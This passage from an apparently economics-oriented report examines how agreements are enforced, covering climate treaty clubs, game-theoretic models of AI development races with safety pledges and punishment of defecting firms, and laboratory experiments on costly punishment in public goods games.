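Real treaties often have many more than three members. Harstad contrasts the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which 37 countries committed to cutting emissions and Canada later withdrew, with the Paris Agreement of 2015, which nearly every country joined. Barrett's trade-off offers an explanation. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, written after the Paris conference, Barrett (2015) asked whether 195 states could agree because the agreement required very little of them.

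In other work, Barrett found that under a somewhat weaker assumption about rational behaviour, countries often do better with a modest treaty that everyone joins than with a demanding one that few join.

The trade-off may also come partly from how economists model the problem. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that it follows from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. When he let states set different levels, the trade-off disappeared for a broad class of problems. An industry could likewise set strict limits for its leading firms and lighter ones for small firms that could not otherwise afford to join. But a large firm might then exaggerate its costs to get the lighter limits.

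Harstad describes how varying an agreement's length can attract more members. If one country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Countries invest less in clean technology under short agreements, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, and the others will demand larger cuts from it at the next negotiation. The prospect of this waste discourages countries from staying out. But when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the order of decisions so that members no longer had this reason to delay investment, the coalition became small again.

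### Clubs and penalties on outsiders

An outsider stays out because it gets the benefit of the agreement anyway. The members could change this by tying the agreement to a club good, such as shared accident reports or insurance. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) laid the groundwork by studying goods that are neither wholly private nor open to all. Its main example is a swimming pool, where each additional member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club is the best size when these two effects balance.

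Accident prevention in an industry is usually not a club good, because a firm can't stop its rivals from benefiting. Trade association membership is a club good, and the American chemical industry's association made a safety programme, Responsible Care, a condition of joining. The clubs in Buchanan's theory limit their size to prevent crowding, whereas a safety club aims to include every firm in the industry.

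Suppose the members in the example impose a penalty on each outsider. A firm that leaves an agreement of four or more saves 0.6, the cost of restraint minus the benefit it gets from its own restraint. Once the penalty reaches 0.6, firms no longer gain by leaving, so all ten stay and each gains 3. If outsiders also gain 0.5 from business that the members turn away, the penalty has to reach 1.1.

A smaller penalty can keep all ten firms in a less demanding agreement. If each firm restrained itself half as much, at half the cost and half the benefit, it would save only 0.3 by leaving, so a penalty of 0.3 would be enough to keep it in. The industry would then gain 15, compared with 9 under the deep agreement that three firms sign without any penalty.

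The penalty for staying out may depend on how many firms have already joined. Suppose members share accident reports, and each other member's reports are worth 0.1 to a firm. An agreement of three still doesn't grow, because a fourth firm would gain only 0.3 from the reports and lose 0.6 by restraining itself. With seven members, the reports are worth 0.7 to the next firm, so it joins, and so do the rest. Agreements of three and of ten are both stable, and which one the industry gets depends on whether enough firms join at about the same time. Similarly, Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when a treaty's members impose trade sanctions on non-signatories, each country prefers to join if enough others do.

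### Who pays for the penalty

The threat of exclusion has to be credible, even though the members never carry it out if all ten firms stay. Suppose one firm leaves and excluding it costs each of the other nine 0.1 per period, perhaps because they lose its accident reports. They earn 2.6 each if they do nothing and 2.5 if they exclude it. They would gain 0.4 each if the firm came back, so a short exclusion is worth its cost if they expect it to work. If the outsider is unlikely to return, they lose 0.1 each per period for little or no benefit. Even when exclusion works, each member has an incentive to leave it to the others (second-order free riding), especially if eight firms can impose the penalty as well as nine.

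The stability tests assume that firms keep the agreements they sign. McEvoy and Stranlund dropped that assumption and had members fund an independent body that audits them and fines cheats. In the ten-firm example, a member saves 0.6 by cheating. If the largest possible fine is 1.2, the body has to audit each member half the time to deter cheating, and if an audit costs 0.6, each member pays 0.3.

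When outsiders face no penalty, the cost of audits can make the agreement larger. Membership now costs 1.3, so three firms no longer gain by acting and a fourth has to join. The industry's total gain, after paying for the audits, rises from 9 to 10.8 because one more firm restrains itself. McEvoy and Stranlund found that costly enforcement has this effect in general, but also makes fewer agreements worth forming.

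But the same cost can undo an agreement that depends on penalizing outsiders. Once members pay for audits, leaving saves a firm 0.9, so the penalty of 0.6 that kept all ten firms in is no longer enough. Firms leave until only four remain. The members could raise the penalty to 0.9, but a harsher penalty may cost more to maintain. If every extra 0.1 of penalty costs each member another 0.1, the saving from leaving grows as fast as the penalty, and the penalty never becomes large enough.

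### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a penalty meant to benefit those who impose it. He observed that trigger strategies and similar threats work poorly in large groups because they "punish the punishers", and suggested penalizing outsiders through a separate relationship, international trade. Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, which each could reach through a tax or tradable permits, and would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. A small tariff usually benefits the country that charges it, because foreign sellers absorb part of the cost.

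He tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, each pursuing its own income. A club counted as stable only if no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving together. This test is stricter than the one d'Aspremont and colleagues used, which considered one firm at a time. He tried four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10%.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all regions join | What the tariff achieved |
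|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions joined at a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All regions joined at a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% or more secured over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stayed out even at 10% |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. When Nordhaus started the model with the Kyoto Protocol's original members and no tariff, the treaty collapsed in every simulation.

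The club failed at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff's damage to an outsider stays the same. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which did little harm because few members charged it. The penalty eases the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments but does not remove it.

In the model, the United States' incentive to join a club of high-income countries comes mostly from tariff income. With a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade, and joining would earn it $36.7 billion from tariffs on countries still outside. That income would disappear if every country joined. Even then, by his estimate, a 2% tariff would cost the United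 States about $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out, more than it would save by not joining.

### Objections to the club

Nordhaus called his results an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal. The most serious objection is that the model assumes countries outside the club do not answer its tariffs with their own. If they did, members would lose some of the income that makes the threat credible. Nordhaus recognized that his tariff would conflict with existing trade law, and proposed amending the law to allow it and to forbid retaliation. Countries that expected to stay outside would have little reason to agree to that. He also warned that the plan could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build.

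Another objection is that the model covers a single period, while an efficient climate policy would raise the carbon price over time. Since the tariff worked well only up to a carbon price of about $50, a club that was stable at first might later lose members. The club would also treat all countries alike, although Nordhaus suggested exempting the poorest. South Africa joined in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, mainly because its economy produces so much carbon, while Canada joined in 88%.

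Nordhaus ruled out payments between members. Such payments can help two firms settle a breach, but among three or more members they can break up an agreement. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can go on without end. A safety agreement that relied on compensation would need a rule for dividing the money, one that a majority could not easily reopen.

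The best evidence from a real treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India at first refused to sign because it planned to produce more of these chemicals. It signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members had promised payments to help it switch. The case supports the idea that exclusion can bring in an outsider, but India faced the trade restrictions and the offer of money at the same time, so the case can't show which mattered more.

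Nordhaus renewed his argument in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). Work since then has developed the theory further but has not put a tariff club into practice. *Earth stewardship*, drawing on work by Al Khourdajie and Finus, describes how trade benefits reserved for members could lead to full participation in the long run. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a club that needs no tariffs. Members pay into a common fund and get money back as they cut emissions, so a member that stops cutting loses its refund. This gives members a reason to stay and comply, but countries still have to be willing to make the first payment.

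*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* examines a simpler scheme, in which each of two countries promises to add to its own emissions cuts in proportion to the other's. The promises lead to larger cuts as long as they are binding. If both countries can go back on them, neither cuts more than it would have anyway. Firms, unlike governments, can write such promises into contracts that a court will enforce.

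Firms can't charge tariffs, so their closest equivalent is to raise an outsider's costs in a way that brings the members business. They might persuade large buyers to accept only certified products, or charge outsiders more for something the members control. Members would gladly carry out such a threat because they would profit from each firm that stayed outside, as the United States does in Nordhaus's example. But that profit also gives them a reason to shut out careful newcomers, which is why competition law treats this kind of exclusion with suspicion.

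## Models of technology races in which firms punish each other

Unlike a country that leaves a climate treaty, a firm that breaks a safety agreement in a technology race may not have to deal with the other parties again, because the first firm to finish can take most of the market and leave its rivals unable to respond. Researchers have modelled such races since about 2013, mostly with AI in mind. In a few of these models, firms can pledge to be safe and punish those that break the pledge.

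*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the first of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is how much each would mind another's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

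When the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces that chance to zero. If the enmity stays at 1, letting the two teams see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

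Each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't punish a rival for anything.

### Why matching fails in a short race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) splits the race into rounds so that firms can react to each other. Two firms must each complete W steps. A firm that works safely completes one step per round, and a firm that works unsafely completes s steps. In each round the firms share a small income from their existing products, and a safe firm pays a small cost for its precautions. The first firm to finish wins a prize B, or the two share it if they finish together. A firm that has worked unsafely throughout has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it earned.

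In the main example, the race has 100 steps, the prize is 10,000 and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Income from existing products hardly matters, because it is at most 2.4 a round for each firm, while the prize is 100 per step. The table gives each firm's average payoff per round, with the prize per step (B/W) counted as 1.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
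| **Firm works safely** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Firm works unsafely** | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

An unsafe firm finishes in less time, so the prize is worth s times as much per round, but the firm keeps it only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. When p is 0.6, two safe firms earn 0.5 each. An unsafe firm earns 0.6 against a safe firm, which earns nothing, and two unsafe firms earn 0.3 each.

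Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones if 0.5 is more than 0.75(1 − p), which means the risk p is above 1/3. In the model, 100 firms race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is earning more, with an occasional random experiment. Unsafe work takes over if it earns more than safe work against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which happens when the risk is below 7/9. So when the risk is between 1/3 and 7/9, unsafe work takes over even though every firm would be better off if all were safe.

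Within this range, a firm's reason for racing depends on the risk. Below a risk of 2/3, a firm earns more by racing even when it is certain that its rival is safe. Between 2/3 and 7/9, it would rather stay safe if its rival does too, and it races only because it fears losing everything to an unsafe rival. Reassurance that the rival will stay safe could therefore help only in the upper part of the range.

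Adding firms makes the problem worse. With five firms, safety is better for all but loses out to racing in the range from 0.33 to 0.94, because it is more likely that at least one firm races, and that firm wins.

Han and colleagues included a trigger strategy, in which a firm starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. The strategy doesn't help, because a firm using it against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. Both then work at the same speed, so the firm finishes second and gets none of the prize. Being matched doesn't hurt the rival, since it was going to win anyway.

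Matching works much better in a long race, where the prize is so distant that firms rely on their income from each round. With the same income and cost figures and no outside monitoring, firms that match prevail over unsafe ones once the disaster risk exceeds 25%, while firms that are always safe do so only above 64%. The case for competitive punishment therefore depends heavily on whether an early lead decides the race.

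### Pledging and punishing

The same four researchers then modelled another way for firms to respond in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Before the race, two firms may pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. Each firm follows one of five strategies, with the paper's labels in brackets.

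| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct in the race | Punishes a broken pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher (PS) | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledged, otherwise unsafe | Yes |
| Loyal non-punisher (AS-in) | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledged, otherwise unsafe | No |
| Defector (AU-in) | Yes | Always unsafe | No |
| Careful outsider (AS-out) | No | Always safe | No |
| Racing outsider (AU-out) | No | Always unsafe | No |

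Once a defector has worked unsafely, the punisher slows it by a fixed amount for the rest of the race, and also slows itself by another amount. The researchers compared a punishment that slows the punisher by 0.3 and the defector by 1 with one that slows both by 1.

When punishing slows the punisher only a little, the defector's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher overtakes the defector and finishes in about 142 rounds, while the defector would have needed 198. Breaking the pledge therefore earns the defector almost nothing. The punisher gets the whole prize, so it has no reason to leave the punishing to others.

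With costly punishment, the punisher stops advancing and the defector continues at a speed of 0.5. The defector still wins, but it takes 198 rounds instead of 67, which cuts its payoff from 0.6 to about 0.2 when the disaster risk is 0.6. Punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff very little, because the punisher had already lost the race.

The lower payoff doesn't always deter defection. Leaving aside any cost of making the pledge, defectors do better than punishers until the risk reaches about 0.6. Below a risk of 1/3, every firm would rather race openly. Han and colleagues accordingly found that defectors persist in their simulations when punishment is costly, and recommended that participants have an effective way to punish defectors, such as damaging their public reputation.

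Second-order free riding also occurs in these models. While no firm is breaking its pledge, firms that keep their pledges but would never punish earn exactly as much as punishers, so they can replace punishers by chance. Once enough of them have done so, defectors can spread.

Replacing the punisher with an outside body that slows only pledge-breakers gave similar results.

### Firms that refuse to pledge

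In this model, a firm that pledges stops working safely when its rival has not pledged. This is a form of matching, and nobody punishes the outsider. At a risk of 0.6, a pledged firm and a racing outsider earn 0.3 each, whereas the pledged firm would earn nothing if it stayed safe.

This rule explains much of the model's success. Because a pledged firm and a racing outsider earn the same when they meet, the strategy that earns more against its own kind spreads. Pledged firms earn 0.5 when they meet each other and racing outsiders earn 0.75(1 − p), so pledging spreads when the risk p is above 1/3. Two safe firms also do better than two unsafe ones above this threshold.

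The pledge also puts firms that work safely but prefer not to sign at a disadvantage. Such a firm loses to every pledged firm it meets, and the pledged firm earns 0.6 by racing against it, so signing matters more than working safely.

The bigger difficulty is that firms in the model meet in separate pairs, so a firm can be safe towards a fellow signatory and unsafe towards an outsider. A real company usually can't do this. If an AI company drops its safety tests to keep up with one outsider, it has dropped them for everyone, and the other members will see a broken pledge. A single outsider could then bring down an agreement among many firms, whereas in the model it affects only its own pairings. Han and colleagues left pledges among larger groups to future work.

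### Punishing everyone who takes risks

The pledge model addressed a problem the group had found in earlier work. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, safe firms punish any rival that works unsafely, whether or not it promised to be safe. Even a fairly inefficient punishment reduces unsafe work when the disaster risk is between 1/3 and 7/9. But when punishing harms the punisher little and the rival a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking at lower disaster risks, where the researchers think firms should take risks. At a disaster risk of 0.2, two unsafe firms would earn 0.6 each and two safe ones 0.5, yet punishers can still come to dominate, which the researchers call over-regulation. Pledges avoid this because a firm that wants to race can decline to sign.

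They also tried rewards, in which a safe firm speeds up another safe firm at a cost to itself. With a speed-up of 3 and a cost of 1.5, safe work can spread at risks above 0.44 instead of 0.78. Rewards didn't cause over-regulation. But a firm that accepts rewards and never gives any always earns more than one that gives them, so few firms keep giving them. When the researchers combined rewards with punishment, punishment largely displaced rewards.

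In these models, over-regulation means that firms earn less than they could, without counting the effects on anyone else. A rule that prevents a one-in-five chance of disaster therefore counts as over-regulation if the firms would have earned more on average without it. This is a strange standard if the disaster could hurt people outside the race.

The punishments in the example are also strong, cutting the defector's speed by two-thirds from the next round on. The group suggested that a firm can slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities and the media, or by refusing to share knowledge and collaborate with it. These measures might barely slow a leading company that does its own research.

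### When a disaster strikes both firms

In *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster is equally bad for every team, but the later models described so far assume that it ruins only the firm that took the risk. Han and colleagues tested the later assumption in their 2019 paper by letting the safe rival also lose some or all of its payoff. This changed little in a short race, because a safe firm racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and so has almost nothing left to lose in the model. A real disaster could cost the safe firm far more than its stake in the race, including its existing customers and perhaps its right to operate.

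Firms A and B illustrate the effect. Their payoffs were 10 each if both hold back, 4 each if both race, and 15 for the racing firm and 2 for the other if only one races. Suppose a disaster would cost each firm 40, whoever caused it, and its probability in a given period is zero if both hold back, 3% if one races, and 10% if both race. Each firm's expected loss per period is then 1.2 when one firm races and 4 when both race.

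| | B holds back | B breaks away |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 0.8, B earns 13.8 |
| **A breaks away** | A earns 13.8, B earns 0.8 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

If B breaks away, A now earns 0.8 by staying safe and 0 by matching B. A permanent race would hurt B much more than before, cutting its payoff from 10 to 0 instead of to 4, but A would not want to start one. B can therefore break away and expect A to put up with it. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The danger is that both firms may race because each expects the other to back down.

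A could still race for one period to bring B back. If that worked, A would give up 0.8 once and gain 9.2 in every later period. But the chance of disaster would rise from 3% to 10% while both firms raced.

With these probabilities, a firm no longer gains by matching a rival that breaks away if each firm would lose more than about 29 in a disaster. Breaking away remains tempting until that loss exceeds about 167. Between those figures, the risk of disaster deters a firm from matching a rival but not from breaking away first.

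The result depends on how much danger the second racer adds. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 10% whether one firm races or both do. Each firm then gets 10 if both hold back and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 11 and the other gets −2. If B races, A now does better by racing too (0) than by holding back (−2), because A can't reduce the danger B has already created. A's threat to race is therefore credible again. It is also very effective, since B would gain 1 by cheating and lose 10 in each later period.

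Whether a firm can credibly threaten to race depends on where the technology's danger comes from. If it comes mainly from the most advanced system, a rival that stays just behind adds little to it. If every careless developer is a separate source of accidents, a firm that matches a rival's carelessness makes matters worse for everyone, including itself.

### Recent models of shared disaster

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh take the first view, that only the firm in front creates the danger. They also assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm advances until it decides to stop for good. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is relatively high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

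If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. Both firms may race forever, making disaster certain, if they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks it likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops itself.

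The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to the industry's idea of pacing. Firms can slow down and speed up again at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows with the distance between the leading firm's technology and what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are possible, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium.

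In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so a firm that breaks away gains only a temporary lead. This competitive punishment works only because the model assumes that a firm adds no danger while it is behind, which leaves the follower no reason to hesitate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a joint race would raise both firms' profits by 8% a year, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 4% a year, so they would earn more by pacing together than by racing together only if the race carried a risk equivalent to more than 4% a year. Firms that thought the risk was smaller would race, without counting the harm to everybody else.

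Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability made disaster more likely. The results differ because teams in that model could use what they learned about each other only when choosing how much safety to give up, and couldn't respond afterward.

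Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The catastrophe would harm both states, and the harm can exceed the value of winning. The researchers distinguished four kinds of race.

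| Kind of race | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Each pauses whatever the other does |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, and the state behind it races to overtake |

When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about which abilities are needed to win, their formulas imply that both race if they put the cost of a catastrophe below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a Trust race, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time when both behave alike, it pauses even if the other races. The state behind races unless it puts the cost of catastrophe above about 3.9 times the value of winning, so the leader's pause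 gives it a better chance of winning.

The model has only one round, so neither state can punish the other. The players are governments, not firms, and the paper is a preprint that no journal had reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. This is a reason to check the assumptions carefully, though the four kinds of race would also be useful to someone who opposed a pause.

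A shared risk of catastrophe doesn't always prevent a race. In *Racing to Ruin* and its successor, a race can still occur when the risk is low. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing remains the only rational strategy even when a catastrophe would strike everyone, provided the winner takes nearly everything. It also concludes that verifying AI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

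### What a model without data can show

Han and colleagues used a model because there were too few data on the AI race to study it directly. They showed that, under the model's assumptions, voluntary pledges can work in a race, which disproves any claim that firms would always cheat. The model cannot show that pledges would work among actual AI companies, because nobody has measured the disaster risk, the speed gained by skipping precautions, or how far a punishment slows a rival. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of researchers, which they acknowledged were very uncertain.

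The 2021 paper's claim that pledges bring good outcomes in every scenario of a short race therefore applies only to the settings the researchers tried. In those settings, firms interact two at a time, breaches are discovered immediately, and a disaster ruins only the firm responsible. In the example of A and B, changing the assumption about disasters was enough to undo the threat to race.

Models also help identify which facts to look for. Predicting whether AI companies could hold each other to an agreement requires knowing whether a few months' lead is decisive, how quickly rivals notice a breach, and whether a second careless developer adds much to the danger. An engineer could at least begin to answer the last question. Surveys about the chance of catastrophe won't settle it, because they don't cover who would have to race for the catastrophe to happen.

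Experiments can test how people behave under a model's rules, but not whether those rules resemble the industry. One recent game keeps the main feature of the Han model, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes it. Safe work advances a company by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5. The race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. When it ends, a company that has worked unsafely may lose everything it earned, including the prize.

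In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players' choices depended on what the rival had just done and on the state of the race, which fits the assumption that firms respond to each other. A small model with conditional strategies reproduced the general pattern. But the players could choose only between safe and unsafe work. They had no pledge to break and no way to slow a rival at a loss to themselves, so the results give little evidence about whether people would accept such a loss to punish a rival.

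## Evidence from laboratory experiments on costly punishment

Theory doesn't easily explain why anyone would pay to punish a cheat, so economists have run experiments to see what people do when they get the chance. Most of them use the public goods game, in which each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common project. The project pays every member equally, regardless of who contributed.

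### Paying to take money from a free rider

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens per round. Players could keep their tokens or put them into a shared project, which paid each of the four 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. A contributor therefore gave up 1 token and got back 0.4, the same proportions as in the example of ten firms and a costly precaution. Each player ended the round with 20 tokens if all four kept everything and 32 if all four contributed everything. If three contributed everything and the fourth nothing, the three had 24 each and the free rider had 44.

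In half of the rounds, players then saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's income for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and two cost 2, rising to 30 for ten. In the example, free riding gains a player 12 tokens, but three points take away 13.2, so the three contributors could make free riding unprofitable by spending 1 token each.

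A player interested only in money would not spend a token on punishment. Everyone knew the game lasted ten rounds, so punishing in the last round could bring no later benefit. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn, which is also how an agreement with a fixed expiry date comes undone. In some sessions, Fehr and Gächter also drew new groups from a pool of 24 players each round, so a punisher was unlikely to meet the same people again.

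| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The same people played with and without punishment. In the groups that stayed together, 53% of players contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, and 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with it.

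Contributions regularly fall when players can't punish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than they do, so each round starts from a lower level than the one before.

Players mostly punished those who contributed less than the rest of the group, and they punished larger shortfalls more severely. In the groups that stayed together, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's income. Most players punished for contributing less than all their tokens raised their contribution in the next round.

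People's threats to punish were evidently credible, even though a calculating player would not have carried them out. In an earlier version of their paper, from 1999, Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger, saying that free riding caused strong negative emotions among those who had cooperated. Anger would make threats credible for people, but whether it does so for a firm depends on who makes the firm's decisions and whom they answer to.

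Punishment also reduces the income of both the punisher and the target. At first, groups earned less when they could punish than when they could not. Groups that stayed together earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last round. Groups whose members changed every round earned more only in the last two rounds, by about 10%. The losses come early because players have to punish until others believe that they will. If an industry agreement lasted only two or three product launches, firms might bear the early losses without getting the later gains.

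In their second experiment, published in 2002, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player, according to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Cooperation again rose when players could punish and fell when they could not, but average earnings were lower with punishment.

### When the punishers come last

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reviewed eight earlier experiments in which punishment was possible. Average earnings fell in four, did not change significantly in three and rose in one.

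Their own experiment used pairs instead of groups. The 104 participants, from the Boston area, played many games with different partners, and after each round there was a 75% chance of another. A player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the other player 2 in one version of the game and 3 in the other, or defect, taking 1 unit from the other player. In the punishment sessions, a player could also pay 1 unit to make the other lose 4.

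The trigger-strategy calculation from the theory of repeated games applies directly to this design, because the 75% chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.75. The threshold for sustaining cooperation is about 0.67 in the first version and 0.5 in the second, so the threat of permanent defection should have been enough in both. Without the punishment option, people still cooperated in only 21% of decisions in the first version and 43% in the second. This is consistent with the theory, which says that cooperation is possible above the threshold but not guaranteed.

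With the punishment option, cooperation rose to 52% in the first version of the experiment and 60% in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either version, and the people who punished most tended to earn least. In the first version, the five top earners never punished. Successful players usually responded to defection by defecting, while unsuccessful players punished, which sometimes led the other player to punish back. One pair ended a game with losses of 20 and 14 units.

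Dreber and colleagues considered whether the top earners had been lucky in their partners. They found the same relation when they looked only at responses to a defection, which makes luck a less likely explanation. They also conceded that punishment might raise earnings in longer experiments.

This result favours matching over costly punishment, but it comes from two-player games, where withdrawing cooperation hurts only the player who cheated. In Fehr and Gächter's groups, a player who responded to a free rider by contributing nothing lowered every other player's earnings by 8 tokens, including those of players who had contributed everything. Without the punishment option, this was the only way to respond, and cooperation collapsed. An industry of four or five firms is more like these groups than like a pair.

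### Punishing the wrong firm

Some players punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported in 2008 that this happened in some of the cities where they ran the game. Related experiments in four cities in Russia and Switzerland showed large differences between the two countries. Where punishing cooperators is common, contributing more does not protect a player, so the threat of punishment gives less reason to cooperate.

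Fehr and Gächter saw a little punishment of cooperators in Zurich and asked their participants about it afterwards. One explanation was revenge. People who had lost tokens assumed that cooperators were responsible and punished them in return, though they couldn't know who had punished whom. Another was that some players wanted to earn more than the others in their group.

The second motive is a concern for industry agreements. A student gained no money from a groupmate's loss, but a firm often gains customers when a competitor is weakened. A firm therefore has more reason to punish a loyal member, and it could present the punishment as enforcement. Having someone else decide whom to punish may help. In one later experiment, punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges made that decision.

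### Who pays for the punishing

Punishers in these games paid with their own tokens, while everyone in the group benefited if the free rider reformed. Each player could have left the expense to others, and this second-order free riding should have ended the punishment, but it continued, at least over ten rounds. When researchers varied the cost and strength of punishment in groups of three, its success seemed to depend only on how much free riding the players tolerated.

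An industry is more likely to hire an inspector than to have each firm punish on its own. Experimenters call the laboratory equivalent pool punishment. Players pay in advance into a fund that is used to punish those who don't contribute to a shared project. A player can then contribute to the project but not to the fund, and so free ride on the players who pay for punishment. In one experiment, pool punishment emerged only if players who did not pay into the fund were also punished. Punishment by individuals was more stable than the researchers had expected, perhaps because it costs nothing when everyone contributes to the project, whereas a fund costs money every round. A safety body that relied on voluntary donations from its members would have the same free-rider problem, so it would need to make payment a condition of membership.

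### Joining a body that binds only its members

In the games described so far, players could not avoid punishment by opting out. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players opt out, which makes their experiment one of the closest to an industry safety agreement.

Groups of four in Amsterdam played together for 20 rounds, again with 20 tokens each per round. At the start of a round, each player said whether they were willing to join a body that would make its members contribute everything. The volunteers learned how many of them there were, then voted on whether to form the body. It formed only if they all agreed, and its members shared a running cost of 2 tokens. The body had no power over players who had not volunteered, so they could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

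The project paid each player 0.4 per token contributed in one version and 0.65 in the other. The table gives each player's income if outsiders contribute nothing. If there is no body and nobody contributes, each player has 20.

| Members | Member's income, return 0.4 | Outsider's income, return 0.4 | Member's income, return 0.65 | Outsider's income, return 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 46.0 |
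| 3 | 23.3 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 59.0 |
| 4 | 31.5 | none left outside | 51.5 | none left outside |

This is a small-scale version of the stable coalition problem. At the lower return, players would lose by forming a body of two but gain by forming a body of three, so theory predicts that three will form a body and the fourth will free-ride on it. At the higher return, it predicts two members and two outsiders.

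Of the bodies that players formed, 83% at the lower return and 68% at the higher one included all four players, mostly because volunteers usually voted against going ahead when someone stayed out. At the lower return, three volunteers would each have earned 23.3 instead of 20 by going ahead, but they did so only 23% of the time. At the higher return, they would each have earned 38.3 instead of 20, but still went ahead only 37% of the time. When all four volunteered, they formed the body 69% of the time at the lower return and 91% at the higher.

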